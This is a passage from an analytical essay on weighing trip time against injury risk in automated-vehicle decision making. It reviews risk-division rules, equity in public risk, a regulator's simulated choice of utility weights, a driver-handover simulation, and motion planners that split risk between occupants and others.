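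Another objection is that time savings too small for any passenger to notice can together outweigh a life. In the fleet example, passing vans at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves 4.8 seconds at a time, which adds up to 22,500 to 135,000 hours per death, depending on the injury curve. Forty years of life are about 350,000 hours, so if an hour of travel counts as much as an hour of life, the time saved doesn't outweigh the death. But if pedestrians stepped out a tenth as often, the fleet would save 225,000 to 1.35 million hours per death, which could be enough to outweigh it.

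Critics say that nobody should do this calculation. Slowing down delays each passenger by at most 4.8 seconds per van, while failing to slow down could kill a pedestrian, so anyone who compares losses person by person will side with the pedestrian. Defenders compare the losses before anyone knows who will step out. At that point, each pass has between a one in 100 million and a one in 17 million chance of killing someone, and people often take small risks themselves to save a few seconds.

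The dispute is partly about which moment matters. The critics have a better case against a fleet than against a single driver, because over enough millions of passes somebody will almost certainly die, even if nobody can tell who. But comparing losses one at a time would also rule out 30 km/h, since 20 km/h is safer still and delays each passenger by only another 6 seconds. Ignoring savings below, say, ten seconds doesn't solve the problem, because a car that slows down for a hundred vans on one trip arrives eight minutes later, which the passenger will notice.

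Vision Zero, the road safety policy that Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, is based on the ethical premise that planners may never exchange life and health for other benefits, such as shorter trips. It aims for a road system in which nobody dies or is seriously injured. Planners should therefore limit speeds to what the human body can survive in the crashes that a road makes possible, which means about 30 km/h where cars and pedestrians can collide. But on Hussain and colleagues' pooled curve, 5% of pedestrians hit at that speed die. A policy that gave no value to travel time would have set a lower speed, so in practice Vision Zero works more like a limit on risk than a ban on it.

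Supporters of Vision Zero can answer that their approach treats a death as a failure, so the designers of the road have to change something. Under an exchange rate, by contrast, a death at the optimal speed is an outcome the developer has already accepted, and nobody has to do anything about it. This difference matters in practice for a company that can use a software update to change how its whole fleet drives.

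The last objection is that a weight of 0.8 looks like a measurement, but nobody has measured it. The two injury curves differ sixfold on the risk of death at 32 km/h, and people may reject the exchange rate that their own weights imply. Goodall concedes that reducing death, injury and property damage to comparable numbers is problematic, but adds that a vehicle has no real way to evaluate risk without some ethical guidance.

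A rough range for the value of avoiding a collision is often enough to choose a speed. Passing the van at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 1.8 seconds and, with the pedestrian 15 m ahead, adds one collision per million passes, so it saves 30,000 minutes per additional collision. Someone who can't say whether avoiding a collision is worth 100,000 minutes or a million should choose 40 km/h in either case. If the time saved per additional collision falls inside the range, the developer can publish the range and the value that the car uses. Withholding them wouldn't make the developer's judgment more precise, and the car would still have to drive at some speed.

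### Rules for dividing risk

Much of the disagreement is about who bears the risk, which can be illustrated with two options that take the same time. Suppose a car has to pass a pedestrian on a narrow one-way street with a concrete barrier on the far side. Under option A, the car stays in the middle of the lane, and the risk of serious injury per billion passes is 2 for the occupant and 8 for the pedestrian. Under option B, the car moves closer to the barrier, and the risk is 6 for each of them.

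| Rule | Option A (2 and 8) | Option B (6 and 6) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | 10 | 12 | A |
| Lowest total, outside risk counted three times | 26 | 24 | B |
| Smallest difference between people | 6 | 0 | B |
| Lowest risk for the worst-off person | 8 | 6 | B |
| Lowest total, half of the pedestrian's risk discounted for responsibility | 6 | 9 | A |
| Ceiling of 7 per person | above | below | B |

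The *total-risk rule* selects the option with the lowest total risk to everyone involved. It favours A, because moving from A to B adds 4 to the occupant's risk and takes only 2 off the pedestrian's. Goodall discusses a duty to act in cases where a vehicle can take on a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. B falls outside those cases because it adds more risk to the occupant than it removes from the pedestrian.

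The total-risk rule does not account for who bears the risk. A car driving between a truck and a small car might lower the total by keeping closer to the small car, because a collision with it would be less severe. Over millions of kilometres, people in small cars would have more crashes and truck drivers fewer.

Geisslinger and colleagues divide the total by the number of road users, so that the cost stays on the same scale in a crowd. This doesn't change the ranking of A and B, but it changes the trade-off with time. If 18 more people are in view, none of them in danger, the average risk under option A falls from 5 to 0.5. On this term alone, the pedestrian's risk counts for a tenth as much against a minute of trip time, though the pedestrian is in as much danger as before.

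Counting outside risk three times gives 26 for A and 24 for B, which reverses the ranking. Any factor above 2 does the same. This is still a weighted sum, and it addresses the complaint that pedestrians get nothing from the trip. But the complaint doesn't determine how large the factor should be. Someone who thinks pedestrians deserve some extra protection could choose 1.5 and still favor A.

The *equality rule* minimises the differences between people's risks. For several people with risks $R_i$, Geisslinger and colleagues average $|R_i - R_j|$ over all pairs. The difference is 6 under A and 0 under B, so the rule ranks B higher. Used alone, the rule absurdly ranks risks of 9 and 9 above A, although both people would be worse off.

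The *worst-off rule*, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to John Rawls's theory of justice, ranks options only by the position of the worst-off person. Applied to risk, it favours B, because the highest individual risk is 6 instead of 8. It also rejects 9 and 9. Its weakness is that it ignores everyone else's risk, so it ranks 6 and 6 above 0 and 6.1, even though the second option would leave the occupant with no risk and the pedestrian with only slightly more.

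Geisslinger and colleagues apply this rule to the greatest possible *harm*, regardless of its probability, which can reverse the result. If the worst outcome under A is a fairly likely bruise and the worst under B is a very unlikely death, their version favours A even though the pedestrian's risk is higher under A. They soften this by raising the harm, a number between 0 and 1, to a power of at least 1. This can shrink the number, but it still doesn't depend on how likely the harm is.

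The *responsibility rule* gives less weight to the risk of people who helped create the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues subtract a share $r_i$ of a responsible person's risk from the total. The share must stay below 1, because at 1 the total would leave out that person's risk. If the pedestrian is walking in the road against the rules and $r_i$ is 0.5, the totals become 6 for A and 9 for B. Even when outside risk counts three times, a share above one third makes A the better option again. The rule can also disadvantage occupants. If the passenger has told the car to hurry and the car discounts the passenger's risk by more than half, the plain total favours B.

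In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) gives a case that makes this rule attractive. Suppose base-jumping, which is parachuting from cliffs and buildings, kills as many people as urban cycling, and a government can afford to make only one of them safer. Bovens thinks it reasonable to choose cycling, because base-jumpers take on high risks voluntarily. Some people may also step in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop, and Geisslinger and colleagues hope the rule will discourage this.

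The case is much weaker for a child who runs into the road. The child may have broken a traffic rule but can't carry an adult's responsibility for it, and the car has a fraction of a second to tell a child from an adult. Vision Zero, by contrast, is based on the assumption that people will make mistakes, and it gives the system's designers the final responsibility for making sure that nobody dies as a result.

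Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough, and they combine several in a weighted sum. If only the total-risk and equality terms are counted, B becomes the better option once the weight on equality is more than a sixth of the weight on the average risk. A developer who combines the rules still has to choose weights, and it is even harder to ask people about weights on ethical principles than about weights on minutes and injuries.

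### Ceilings and priorities

The rules so far cover how to divide risk. A developer can also set a *risk ceiling*, a level of risk that the car may not exceed to save any amount of time. With a ceiling of 7 per person, the car may not choose A, however many minutes it saves. This partly addresses the worry about tiny savings adding up, because no number of passengers saving time can justify a pass that puts one pedestrian above 7. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car that would exceed the ceiling by overtaking cyclists has to stay behind them. If every option exceeds the ceiling, their planner ignores trip time and comfort and considers only risk.

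The rule doesn't rank options below the ceiling. It allows option B, but also an option with risks of 1 and 1, so the developer needs another rule to choose between them. The effect also depends on what the ceiling covers. If it applies to each pass separately, a pedestrian who meets ten cars on the way to work can face a total risk of 60 without any car breaking the rule.

Somebody also has to set the risk ceiling, and a stricter ceiling means slower trips. Whoever sets it therefore still trades safety against time, but does so once, in advance, instead of at every crossing. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication of where to set the ceiling, though they expect that automated vehicles will have to be much safer to be widely accepted.

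In a *priority ordering*, a lower objective counts only between options that tie on all the higher ones. If the pedestrian's safety comes first and the occupant's second, B is better, and would be even if it gave the occupant a risk of 500. If total risk comes first and trip time second, A is better than B, but staying parked in the driveway is better than both. Trip time can't change that ranking, because driving never ties with staying parked on total risk.

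Goodall illustrates this with the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. A driverless car that followed this law literally "may refuse to shift into gear", because entering traffic carries some risk of hurting someone. The law would also forbid braking hard to avoid a crash, because the occupants could suffer whiplash.

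A developer can get the car moving by treating options as tied on safety once no one's risk is above some limit, say 7. The priority ordering then becomes a ceiling on risk, and only trip time matters below it. An option with risks of 6.9 beats one with risks of 0.1 if it is a second faster, which few people who want to put safety first would accept. A more plausible rule would set a ceiling on each person's risk and an exchange rate between risk and time below it, so that small permitted risks still affect the car's choice.

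### Equal risks and unequal outcomes

Even people who agree that risks should be equal can disagree about which driving policy is best. Keeney showed why in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Sarin's *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (1983) explains the problem using gambles on the lives of two people. In one gamble, a coin flip decides whether both die or neither does. In another, exactly one of them dies, and the coin decides which. In both gambles, each person has a 50% risk of death and the expected number of deaths is one.

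Someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes prefers the second gamble, because it can't kill both people. Someone who wants people to end up equally well or badly off prefers the first, because it never leaves one person alive at the other's expense. If $u(n)$ is the utility of $n$ deaths, the first gamble is better when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(2) > u(1),$$

and the second is better when the inequality points the other way. No utility function can satisfy both preferences. If the two sides are equal, as when the second death is exactly as bad as the first, the decision maker doesn't care whether the deaths come together.

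The same inequality in Keeney's result also determines whether it is good to even out two *independent* risks. Suppose one person has an 80% risk of death and the other 20%, and a policy changes both to 50%. The expected number of deaths stays at one, but the chances that both die and that both live each rise from 16% to 25%, while the chance that exactly one dies falls from 68% to 50%. Anyone who judges policies only by the number of deaths and approves of this change must prefer a gamble on that number to the certainty of its average. Keeney calls such preferences risk prone, and they conflict with an aversion to catastrophes.

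In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, a small empirical follow-up to *Equity and Public Risk*, most respondents showed catastrophe aversion rather than a preference for equity. Bovens thinks that avoiding a catastrophe may matter most when the worst outcome is death, and that equality of outcomes may matter most when it is financial ruin.

A faulty software update could make thousands of automated cars misjudge crossings on the same day, whereas ordinary misjudgments injure people in scattered incidents. If the expected number of injuries is the same, a catastrophe-averse regulator will worry more about the update. On a smaller scale, the sign of $K$ in a multiplicative utility function determines whether injuring an occupant and a cyclist in one crash is worse than injuring them in two. Using an additive function is also a moral choice, because it treats the two cases as equally bad.

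### Fair chances

A measure based only on the number of deaths also ignores how fairly the risk is shared. John Broome, whose objection Sarin reports, pointed out that Keeney's measure gives the same value to a coin flip over which of two people dies as to the certain death of the first. Most people would call the coin flip fairer. It gives both people an equal chance of surviving before the event, although the final outcome is just as unequal.

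Expected utility can't account for this preference if the two people's deaths are equally bad, because a coin flip between them then has the same expected utility as either death for certain. Sarin credits Peter Diamond with the general point. To account for the preference, Sarin first calculates each person's overall probability of death, then measures how unequal these probabilities are and adds the result to the score without averaging it over outcomes.

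Sarin's worked example gives weight $a$ to the number of deaths, $b$ to equality of outcomes and $c$ to equality of chances. It uses a catastrophe-averse scale for deaths, on which two deaths are four times as bad as one.

| Gamble | Risk of each person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One coin: both die or neither | 50%, 50% | $-0.5a + b$ |
| A separate coin for each person | 50%, 50% | $-0.375a + 0.5b$ |
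| One coin decides which of the two dies | 50%, 50% | $-0.25a$ |
| The first person dies for certain | 100%, 0% | $-0.25a - c$ |

The first three gambles tie if $b$ is a quarter of $a$. If $b$ is larger, the single coin for both lives is best, and if it is smaller, the coin that picks one victim is best. The certain death of the first person is worse than the coin that picks one victim, as long as equality of chances has any weight.

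For ordinary driving, equality of chances probably matters more than equality of outcomes, because most crashes injure few people but the risk can fall on the same streets and crossings every day. An additive function of injuries scores a policy that spreads ten injuries a year across a city the same as one that puts all ten on the residents of a single street. To prefer the first policy, a developer has to include each person's probability of injury as an attribute or set a limit on that probability that covers repeated exposure. Keeney and Winkler's *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* uses attributes, combining both kinds of equality with loss of life in one utility model.

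Later work has examined how far these aims are compatible. *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* analyses six conditions of equity for two people and identifies the largest sets that a single utility function can satisfy. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, tested cost-benefit analysis, utilitarian methods (which maximise total wellbeing) and prioritarian methods (which give extra weight to people who are worse off). Some of these favour more equal risks and some can be made averse to catastrophes, but none does both. They didn't test methods that rank people from worst-off to best-off, so their result doesn't cover the worst-off rule. *Evaluating life or death prospects* finds that aims about chances and aims about outcomes are easier to respect together when the only possible outcomes are life and death.

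No utility function is neutral, so a developer can't avoid these disputes by choosing one. Keeney's *Ethics, decision analysis, and public risk* (1984) concludes that decision analysis can accommodate utilitarian, deontological, libertarian and egalitarian views, but that any specific analysis has many built-in ethical implications. He therefore wants critics to examine each application instead of the method in general. The scale for harm needs this scrutiny too. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong injury, so they measure harm by the probability of an injury that is at least serious, the third of six grades on a standard medical scale. On their scale, a crash certain to break someone's thigh bone counts as much as one certain to kill.

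## A simulation study that varies the three weights

A developer can't tell from a utility function alone how a car that uses it will drive. Even if the function puts a high weight, such as 0.8, on harm to people outside the vehicle, the number of people the car injures will also depend on the road, the traffic and the manoeuvres open to it. Simulation lets a developer or regulator test different weights without endangering real pedestrians.

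In *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems*, Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua set out the general tree of objectives and built a simulated driving environment. Two shorter papers by overlapping teams describe an exercise in which an imaginary regulator uses the framework. They are a conference paper by Jamson and colleagues and a Spanish overview by Ríos Insua and Naveiro (2023), in *Matemáticas y vehículos autónomos*. Neither describes the simulated road, the manoeuvres the car can choose from, the rule that turns a collision into injuries, or the number of runs. The exercise therefore shows how a regulator could choose weights, but gives little reason to prefer any particular weights on a real road.

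### The regulator's exercise

The regulator sets a safety criterion first and uses it to find acceptable weights. Over a set distance, the mean number of injuries plus two standard deviations must not exceed 1.4, and the mean number of deaths plus two standard deviations must not exceed 0.25. An injured passenger counts the same as an injured pedestrian. The regulator then simulates cars with different weights on trip time, the safety of people inside the car and the safety of people outside it, and checks which cars stay within the limits.

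With the inside weight fixed at 0.1, every trip-time weight of 0.2 or more fails. A trip-time weight of 0.1 passes, which leaves 0.8 for outside safety. The highest trip-time weight that passes lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and Jamson and colleagues note that the regulator could search for it. In their example, the regulator instead makes 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 the industry standard.

A manufacturer then decides that it can sell more cars by protecting its customers better. It keeps the trip-time weight at 0.1 and raises the weight for people inside the car to 0.7, which leaves only 0.2 for people outside. In the simulation, a car with these weights breaks the regulator's limits.

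Ríos Insua and Naveiro give the same account but list the standard as 0.1 for inside safety, 0.1 for outside safety and 0.8 for trip time. This must be a mistake, because they have just explained that trip-time weights of 0.2 and above fail. Such a mistake would be harder to make if the standard were an exchange rate in minutes per injury.

The manufacturer's weights sum to 1, like the standard ones, so the exercise compares weighted sums only with each other. It doesn't test whether the multiplicative function that Jamson and colleagues propose would lead to different driving.

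### Why the manufacturer's weights fail

The failure occurs even though the manufacturer hasn't changed the weight on trip time and safety as a whole still gets 0.9. The weights on the two kinds of harm work separately, and the exchange rates show what has changed. Jamson and colleagues don't give the ranges of their attributes, so the table uses the earlier example's ranges of ten minutes of trip time and 0.001 expected injuries to each group.

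| Weights (time, inside, outside) | Minutes per injury inside | Minutes per injury outside | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 (standard) | 10,000 | 80,000 | yes |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 5,000 | 35,000 | no |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 3,300 | 20,000 | no |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 (manufacturer) | 70,000 | 20,000 | no |

The manufacturer's car trades trip time against harm to people outside at the same rate as a car with a trip-time weight of 0.3, which the regulator has already rejected. The rates are equal whatever the ranges are, because both cars give harm to people outside twice the weight of trip time. The two cars therefore make the same choice when a manoeuvre affects only trip time and people outside.

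Passing the parked van is a manoeuvre of this kind. Doing so at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30,000 minutes for each additional collision. If each collision counts as one injury, a car with the standard weights chooses 40 km/h, and a car with the manufacturer's weights chooses 50. The high inside weight does not slow the car, because a collision with a pedestrian does its occupants little harm.

In other manoeuvres, a high inside weight can protect everybody. For example, it makes the car wait for a longer gap before turning across traffic, which also protects the people in the oncoming car. Whether the manufacturer's weights raise the total number of injuries therefore depends on the mix of situations, and they might have passed on a simulated motorway without pedestrians.

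The manufacturer's weights also favor passengers too heavily over people outside the car. If both kinds of harm have the same range, the car will accept three additional injuries outside to prevent one inside. The standard errs in the opposite direction, since a car that follows it will accept seven injuries inside to prevent one outside. Neither set of weights counts everyone equally. Ríos Insua and Naveiro associate an egalitarian position with equal weights on the safety of the car's passengers and of passengers in other vehicles.

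With a trip-time weight of 0.1, equal weights for passengers and people outside the car would be 0.45 each. A car with these weights would never cause two injuries in one group to prevent one in the other. But its exchange rate for people outside would be 45,000 minutes per injury, well below the standard's 80,000, so it might fail to meet the limits because it drives too fast past parked vans. Neither paper reports this case, and the regulator would have to simulate it to find out.

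### How strict the limits are

The limit of 1.4 injuries is much stricter than it looks, because the mean plus *two standard deviations* has to stay below it. Suppose that crashes happen independently and that each injures one person. The number of injuries over the set distance then follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean $\lambda$. The criterion becomes

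$$\lambda + 2\sqrt{\lambda} \le 1.4,$$

which allows an average of about 0.30 injuries. For deaths, the limit of 0.25 allows an average of about 0.014.

How strict the criterion is depends on the distance, which Jamson and colleagues leave as "X kms". If X is 1,000, the criterion permits a death every 72,000 km, less than many cars cover in their lifetime. If X is 10 million, it permits one every 720 million km. The weights that pass would change with X, so the finding that 0.1 is admissible and 0.2 is not applies only to this simulation and its unstated distance.

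Adding the standard deviation also makes the criterion averse to crashes that injure several people. If every crash injures two people instead of one and crashes are half as frequent, the average number of injuries stays the same, but the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the highest permissible average falls from 0.30 to 0.18. The regulator in the exercise penalises multiple injuries in its criterion but then prescribes a weighted sum, which ignores whether injuries happen together. A multiplicative function with a negative $K$ would have been useful here, at least for crashes that injure people both inside and outside the car.

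### Who is liable for a change of weights

Jamson and colleagues argue from the simulations that explicit weights make liability easier to assign. They expect a regulator to limit the range of weights and a manufacturer to sell its cars with recommended settings inside that range. Owners might then be free to adjust the settings, but they may take on more liability if they do, especially if they go beyond the legal limits. If a car with an inside weight of 0.7 injures or kills someone, investigators can simulate that setting, find that it breaks the safety criterion, and reasonably hold the manufacturer liable.

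The simulation gives investigators something to examine besides the manufacturer's intentions, but its results are hard to apply to a single crash. It estimates how many people a setting injures over a long distance, while a court has to deal with one injured cyclist. If the car hit the cyclist because a camera failed, the standard weights wouldn't have helped. A better test would be to replay the situation with the standard weights and see whether the car would have slowed down or left more room. A manufacturer that kept to the standard could still be at fault, for instance if its software badly underestimated the chance that the cyclist would swerve.

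Investigators also need to know which weights the car used. If the manufacturer won't disclose them, or if a learning system has no explicit weights, investigators could try to infer weights from the driving. *Ethics2vec* (2025) does this in a simple simulation of a car that has to cover 250 km in four hours. The simulation uses ten control laws, each of which sets the car's control input according to its position. They range from aggressive ones, which give more importance to arriving on time, to careful ones, which accept a small increase in accident risk only if it greatly reduces the risk of being late. The method derives the relative weights on accidents and lateness from these trade-offs.

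The calculation assumes that both probabilities are known for each control law. On a real road, an investigator would have to estimate them, and an error in the estimates would cause an error in the weights. Human driving data raise the same difficulty. *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving* (2023) estimates the weights on safety and progress that would make drivers' actions optimal at roundabouts, crosswalks and intersections. Where speed made a significant difference, faster vehicles had lower safety weights.

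People may care less about safety when they are moving fast, in which case no fixed set of weights can reproduce human driving. But the method infers the weights from what the driver did, and if a driver goes ahead, a high weight on progress often makes that action look best. A driver who misjudged a gap could therefore appear not to have minded the risk, and an investigator could make the same mistake about a car.

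### Rocks, puddles and a distracted driver

The same research group's study of driving modes is much easier to check because it gives the probabilities and scores used in the simulation. Both studies belong to Trustonomy, an EU project on trust in automated vehicles, according to the EU's research database (CORDIS's *Building Acceptance and Trust in Autonomous Mobility*). Ríos Insua and colleagues simulate a car that drives itself but sometimes asks a human driver to take over.

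The road is a single straight lane of equal cells, each of which is clear or contains a rock or a puddle. After a clear cell, the next one has a 5% chance of containing a rock and a 5% chance of containing a puddle. With these and the other probabilities in the study, 1,000 cells contain about 44 rocks and 74 puddles on average. The car has to stop for a rock, which then disappears. If the car drives itself through a puddle at top speed, it skids 95% of the time.

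In each time step, the car can advance up to three cells when it drives itself and up to four when the human drives. For each cell, it earns 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5 points at speeds 1 to 4, plus 0.1 if it is driving itself. It loses 10 points for a skid and 100 for a collision with a rock.

The earlier figure of about 83 seconds per collision applies only to a change from speed 2 to speed 3, and the figure differs at other speeds. The table again assumes half-second time steps and leaves out the bonus for automated driving.

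| Change of speed | Points gained per cell | Cells that offset one collision | Time saved over those cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 250 s |
| 2 to 3 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 83 s |
| 3 to 4 | 0.2 | 500 | 21 s |

One calculation in the paper implies a score of 0.4 at speed 4, which would change the last row to 1,000 cells and 42 seconds. Either way, a second saved counts for more when the car is already going fast, because the function rewards speed and each further increase in speed saves less time than the one before. Real driving calls for the opposite, since the harm added per second saved tends to rise with speed. A developer who wants a constant exchange rate should score minutes instead of speed.

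Ríos Insua and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 cells each. The car drove itself most of the time, but it skidded or crashed in more than half of the simulations. Every crash happened while a distracted human was driving, and the researchers conclude that human error, not the self-driving features, caused the accidents.

The set-up made that result close to inevitable. The car's sensors detect every rock three cells ahead, the car never moves more than three cells per step when driving itself, and its choice of speed takes effect at once. A distracted driver sees rocks only two cells ahead, can be moving at four cells per step, and reacts one step late. Distraction is also common, because on a clear road an attentive driver has a 15% chance of becoming distracted at each step, while a distracted driver has only a 5% chance of becoming attentive again. Real sensors miss things, so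 the simulation can't show that automated driving is safer than human driving.

Their second experiment is more informative because it kept the scores the same and changed the rules for handing over control. When the car forecasts a dangerous stretch, it compares the expected utility of the two modes over the next five cells. If human driving has the higher utility, the car asks the driver to take over, unless it estimates a probability above 90% that the driver is distracted. It takes control back once that probability exceeds 75%, or after ten cells. Ríos Insua and colleagues then made the car slower to treat the road as dangerous and had it take back control at 50% instead of 75%. The human drove less, and crashes and skids became much rarer.

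The car's average utility rose too, so the original thresholds were poor even by the car's own scoring. A likely reason is that the comparison covers only the next five cells, while a driver who is attentive at the handover can become distracted and keep driving beyond them. Ríos Insua and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds help determine how much collective risk the system accepts, but they set the values by hand and leave optimizing them to later work.

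This is a problem for a regulator that prescribes only weights. Two cars can have identical utility functions and very different crash rates because one hands over control too readily or doesn't plan far enough ahead. The regulator in the exercise could catch this by testing each manufacturer's complete software against the injury limits. The limits would then protect people, and the prescribed weights would be at most a useful starting point.

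A third experiment varied how wet the road was. The chance of a puddle after a clear cell rose in six steps from 10% to 60%, with 100 simulations at each step. Average utility fell at first because more puddles led to more requests to take over, which put a distracted driver in control more often. Beyond a certain point, utility rose again because the car more often forecast that the driver would do badly and kept control. Testing only the driest and wettest roads would have missed the worst conditions, which lay in between.

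A toy simulation is useful for finding results like these, such as a rule that backfires or a range of conditions in which more danger leads to fewer handovers, and the mechanism is simple enough to follow. The results don't help with the trade-off between passengers and bystanders, because the simulation includes no people outside the car.

### When other drivers react

Ríos Insua and Naveiro give a separate example that includes other people. An automated car on a two-lane road can change lane, stay where it is or make an emergency manoeuvre. A human driver in the next lane sees what it does and then accelerates, slows down or changes lane. The car's utility function adds terms for harm inside the car, harm outside it and speed. In the car's model, the human driver cares only about personal safety and trip time. The weight the driver gives to each is uncertain, so the car simulates many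 possible drivers and counts their responses.

If the car changes lane, the human driver slows down in 86% of these simulations and changes lane in the rest. If the car stays in its lane, the human always accelerates. A simulation that treated the human driver as a moving obstacle could make a lane change look more dangerous than it is, because the obstacle never brakes, or less dangerous, because it never changes lane. The responses come from the car's model of human drivers, and the example doesn't compare them with what people do on real roads.

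The crash rates are far from realistic. On a dry road, the car usually changes lane, and 32% of the interactions end in an accident. Half of these accidents destroy both vehicles and kill people in each. On a wet road, the car usually stays in its lane, and only about 3% of the interactions end in an accident. A lower rate on wet roads makes sense, because changing lane is riskier there and the car avoids it. But if staying in lane is always safe, about one in three lane changes on a dry road ends in a crash. Passengers would not accept that risk, and weights that make the car take it for a quicker trip put a very low value on life.

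Ríos Insua and Naveiro describe simple numerical simulators as only the first stage of testing. More realistic simulators come next, followed by a virtual three-dimensional environment that may include human participants, a physical car on a closed site, and finally real roads. A developer can't carry the weights from one stage to the next unchanged. Simple simulations need frequent crashes, because otherwise a thousand runs would contain hardly any. Suppose a developer adjusts the weights until the simulated car slows down sensibly for a hazard that causes a crash once in 100 passes. On a real street, a similar-looking hazard might cause a crash once in a million passes. The expected harm is then 10,000 times smaller while the time saved is the same, so a car with those weights would hardly slow down. To make it as cautious as in the simulation, the developer would have to raise the exchange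 rate by a factor of 10,000.

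## Simulated motion planners that divide risk between occupants and others

The simulated cars discussed so far choose between a handful of moves. A motion planner on a real car compares many paths several times a second, each time trading progress against risk. Several research groups have designed planners that treat risk to occupants and risk to other people separately, and some have tested them in large collections of short traffic scenes. These scenes are closer to ordinary driving than a lane with rocks and puddles, though the other road users follow fixed tracks and can't react to the car.

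### How a planner scores a path

The planner first predicts where each nearby road user will be over the next few seconds. Each prediction is a probability distribution around a most likely path. The planner then generates possible paths for the car. For each path and each road user, it estimates the probability of a collision and the harm it would do, and multiplies the two to get a risk. It adds penalties for slow progress and for hard braking or steering, and picks the path with the lowest total. The car follows this path for a fraction of a second before the planner starts again with new sensor data.

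Suppose a car catches up with a cyclist on a narrow one-way street with a wall on the far side. It can pass close to the cyclist, wait behind until the street widens, or swing wide and pass near the wall. The table uses invented risks, in injuries per million such manoeuvres. At the earlier exchange rate of 80,000 minutes per injury, one injury per million counts as much as 4.8 seconds of delay, so harm and delay are both counted in seconds.

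| Path | Time lost | Occupants' risk | Cyclist's risk | Cost counting occupants only | Cost counting cyclist only | Cost counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0 s | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| Wait behind | 6 s | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Swing wide | 1 s | 1.5 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 9.2 |

A planner that counts only the occupants' risk passes close to the cyclist, while one that counts only the cyclist's risk swings wide. A planner that counts both risks will wait rather than swing wide, because waiting is much safer for the occupants and almost as safe for the cyclist.

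### Counting everybody's risk

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, compared these three ways of counting, which they call egoistic, altruistic and collective. For another road user $o$ at a future time step $n$, let $R^{\text{in}}_{o,n}$ be the risk to the car and $R^{\text{out}}_{o,n}$ the risk to the other road user. With $N$ other road users in the scene, the three risk costs are

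$$J_{\text{ego}} = \frac{w_R}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{o}\gamma_n R^{\text{in}}_{o,n}, \qquad J_{\text{alt}} = \frac{w_R}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{o}\gamma_n R^{\text{out}}_{o,n}, \qquad J_{\text{col}} = \frac{J_{\text{ego}} + J_{\text{alt}}}{2}.$$

The weight $w_R$ sets how much risk counts relative to progress. The factor $\gamma_n$ discounts risks further in the future, where predictions are less certain. It falls exponentially, at a rate set by a constant. If that constant is 1, a risk at the end of the two-second planning horizon counts about 37% as much as an equal risk now.

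The planner has no term for trip time. It follows a reference path at a reference speed of 10 or 15 m/s, with a penalty that grows with the square of any deviation. At a reference speed of 10 m/s, driving at 9 m/s for one second loses 0.1 seconds and adds a penalty of 1, while driving at 5 m/s loses 0.5 seconds and adds a penalty of 25. The penalty per second lost is therefore five times as high at the lower speed, so the planner does not trade time against risk at a fixed rate. It will take more risk to save a second when the car is crawling than when it is close to the reference speed.

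The tests used 683 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing planners. Of these, 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of a Californian freeway. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car's next move, using three levels. A driver who has the car in their blind spot, for example, can't predict it well and faces more risk from it. The uncertainty level affects only the altruistic and collective costs, so each scene ran seven times.

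In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the altruistic and collective cars stopped and let it pass. In a merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

Across all scenes, the collective car lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic car, and raised its own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic car had the highest total risk. Compared with the collective car, it put its own occupants at much more risk but did not consistently make others much safer, as in the swing past the cyclist.

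The collective car lost almost no progress compared with the egoistic car. At T-junctions it covered 51.7 to 52.0 m on average, compared with 52.3 m for the egoistic car, a delay of at most 0.06 seconds at the reference speed. At merges it ranged from 1 m behind the egoistic car to 1.6 m ahead. The altruistic car lost up to 6 m at T-junctions.

Distance is a poor substitute for trip time, though. On the freeway, the setting with the shortest distance also kept closest to the reference path and speed, so a longer distance there didn't mean better driving. The T-junction scenes are also short, since 52 m takes about five seconds at 10 m/s. If a scene ends while the car is still waiting for a gap, the distance reflects only part of the delay.

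Some of the extra risk to the car may come from averaging the two risks in the collective cost. This gives the car's own risk half the weight it has in the egoistic cost, while the penalty for slow progress stays the same. In the cyclist example, averaging gives costs of 7.4 for passing close, 7.2 for waiting and 5.1 for swinging wide, so the car swings wide instead of waiting. Running the egoistic planner with half the risk weight would show how much of the 7.5% to 8.7% comes from the lower weight, but Tolksdorf and colleagues report no runs with a different $w_R$.

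The spread of results also matters to a regulator who limits the mean plus two standard deviations. With low uncertainty, the collective car's standard deviation of total risk was half the egoistic car's at T-junctions but 45% larger at merges.

These figures are the planner's risk estimates, not counts of collisions or injuries. A lower risk to a driver who can't predict the car could mean that the car surprises that driver less, which would be a benefit. But the other vehicles in the simulation can't react, so a surprised driver never brakes or swerves into someone else.

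### The planner it builds on

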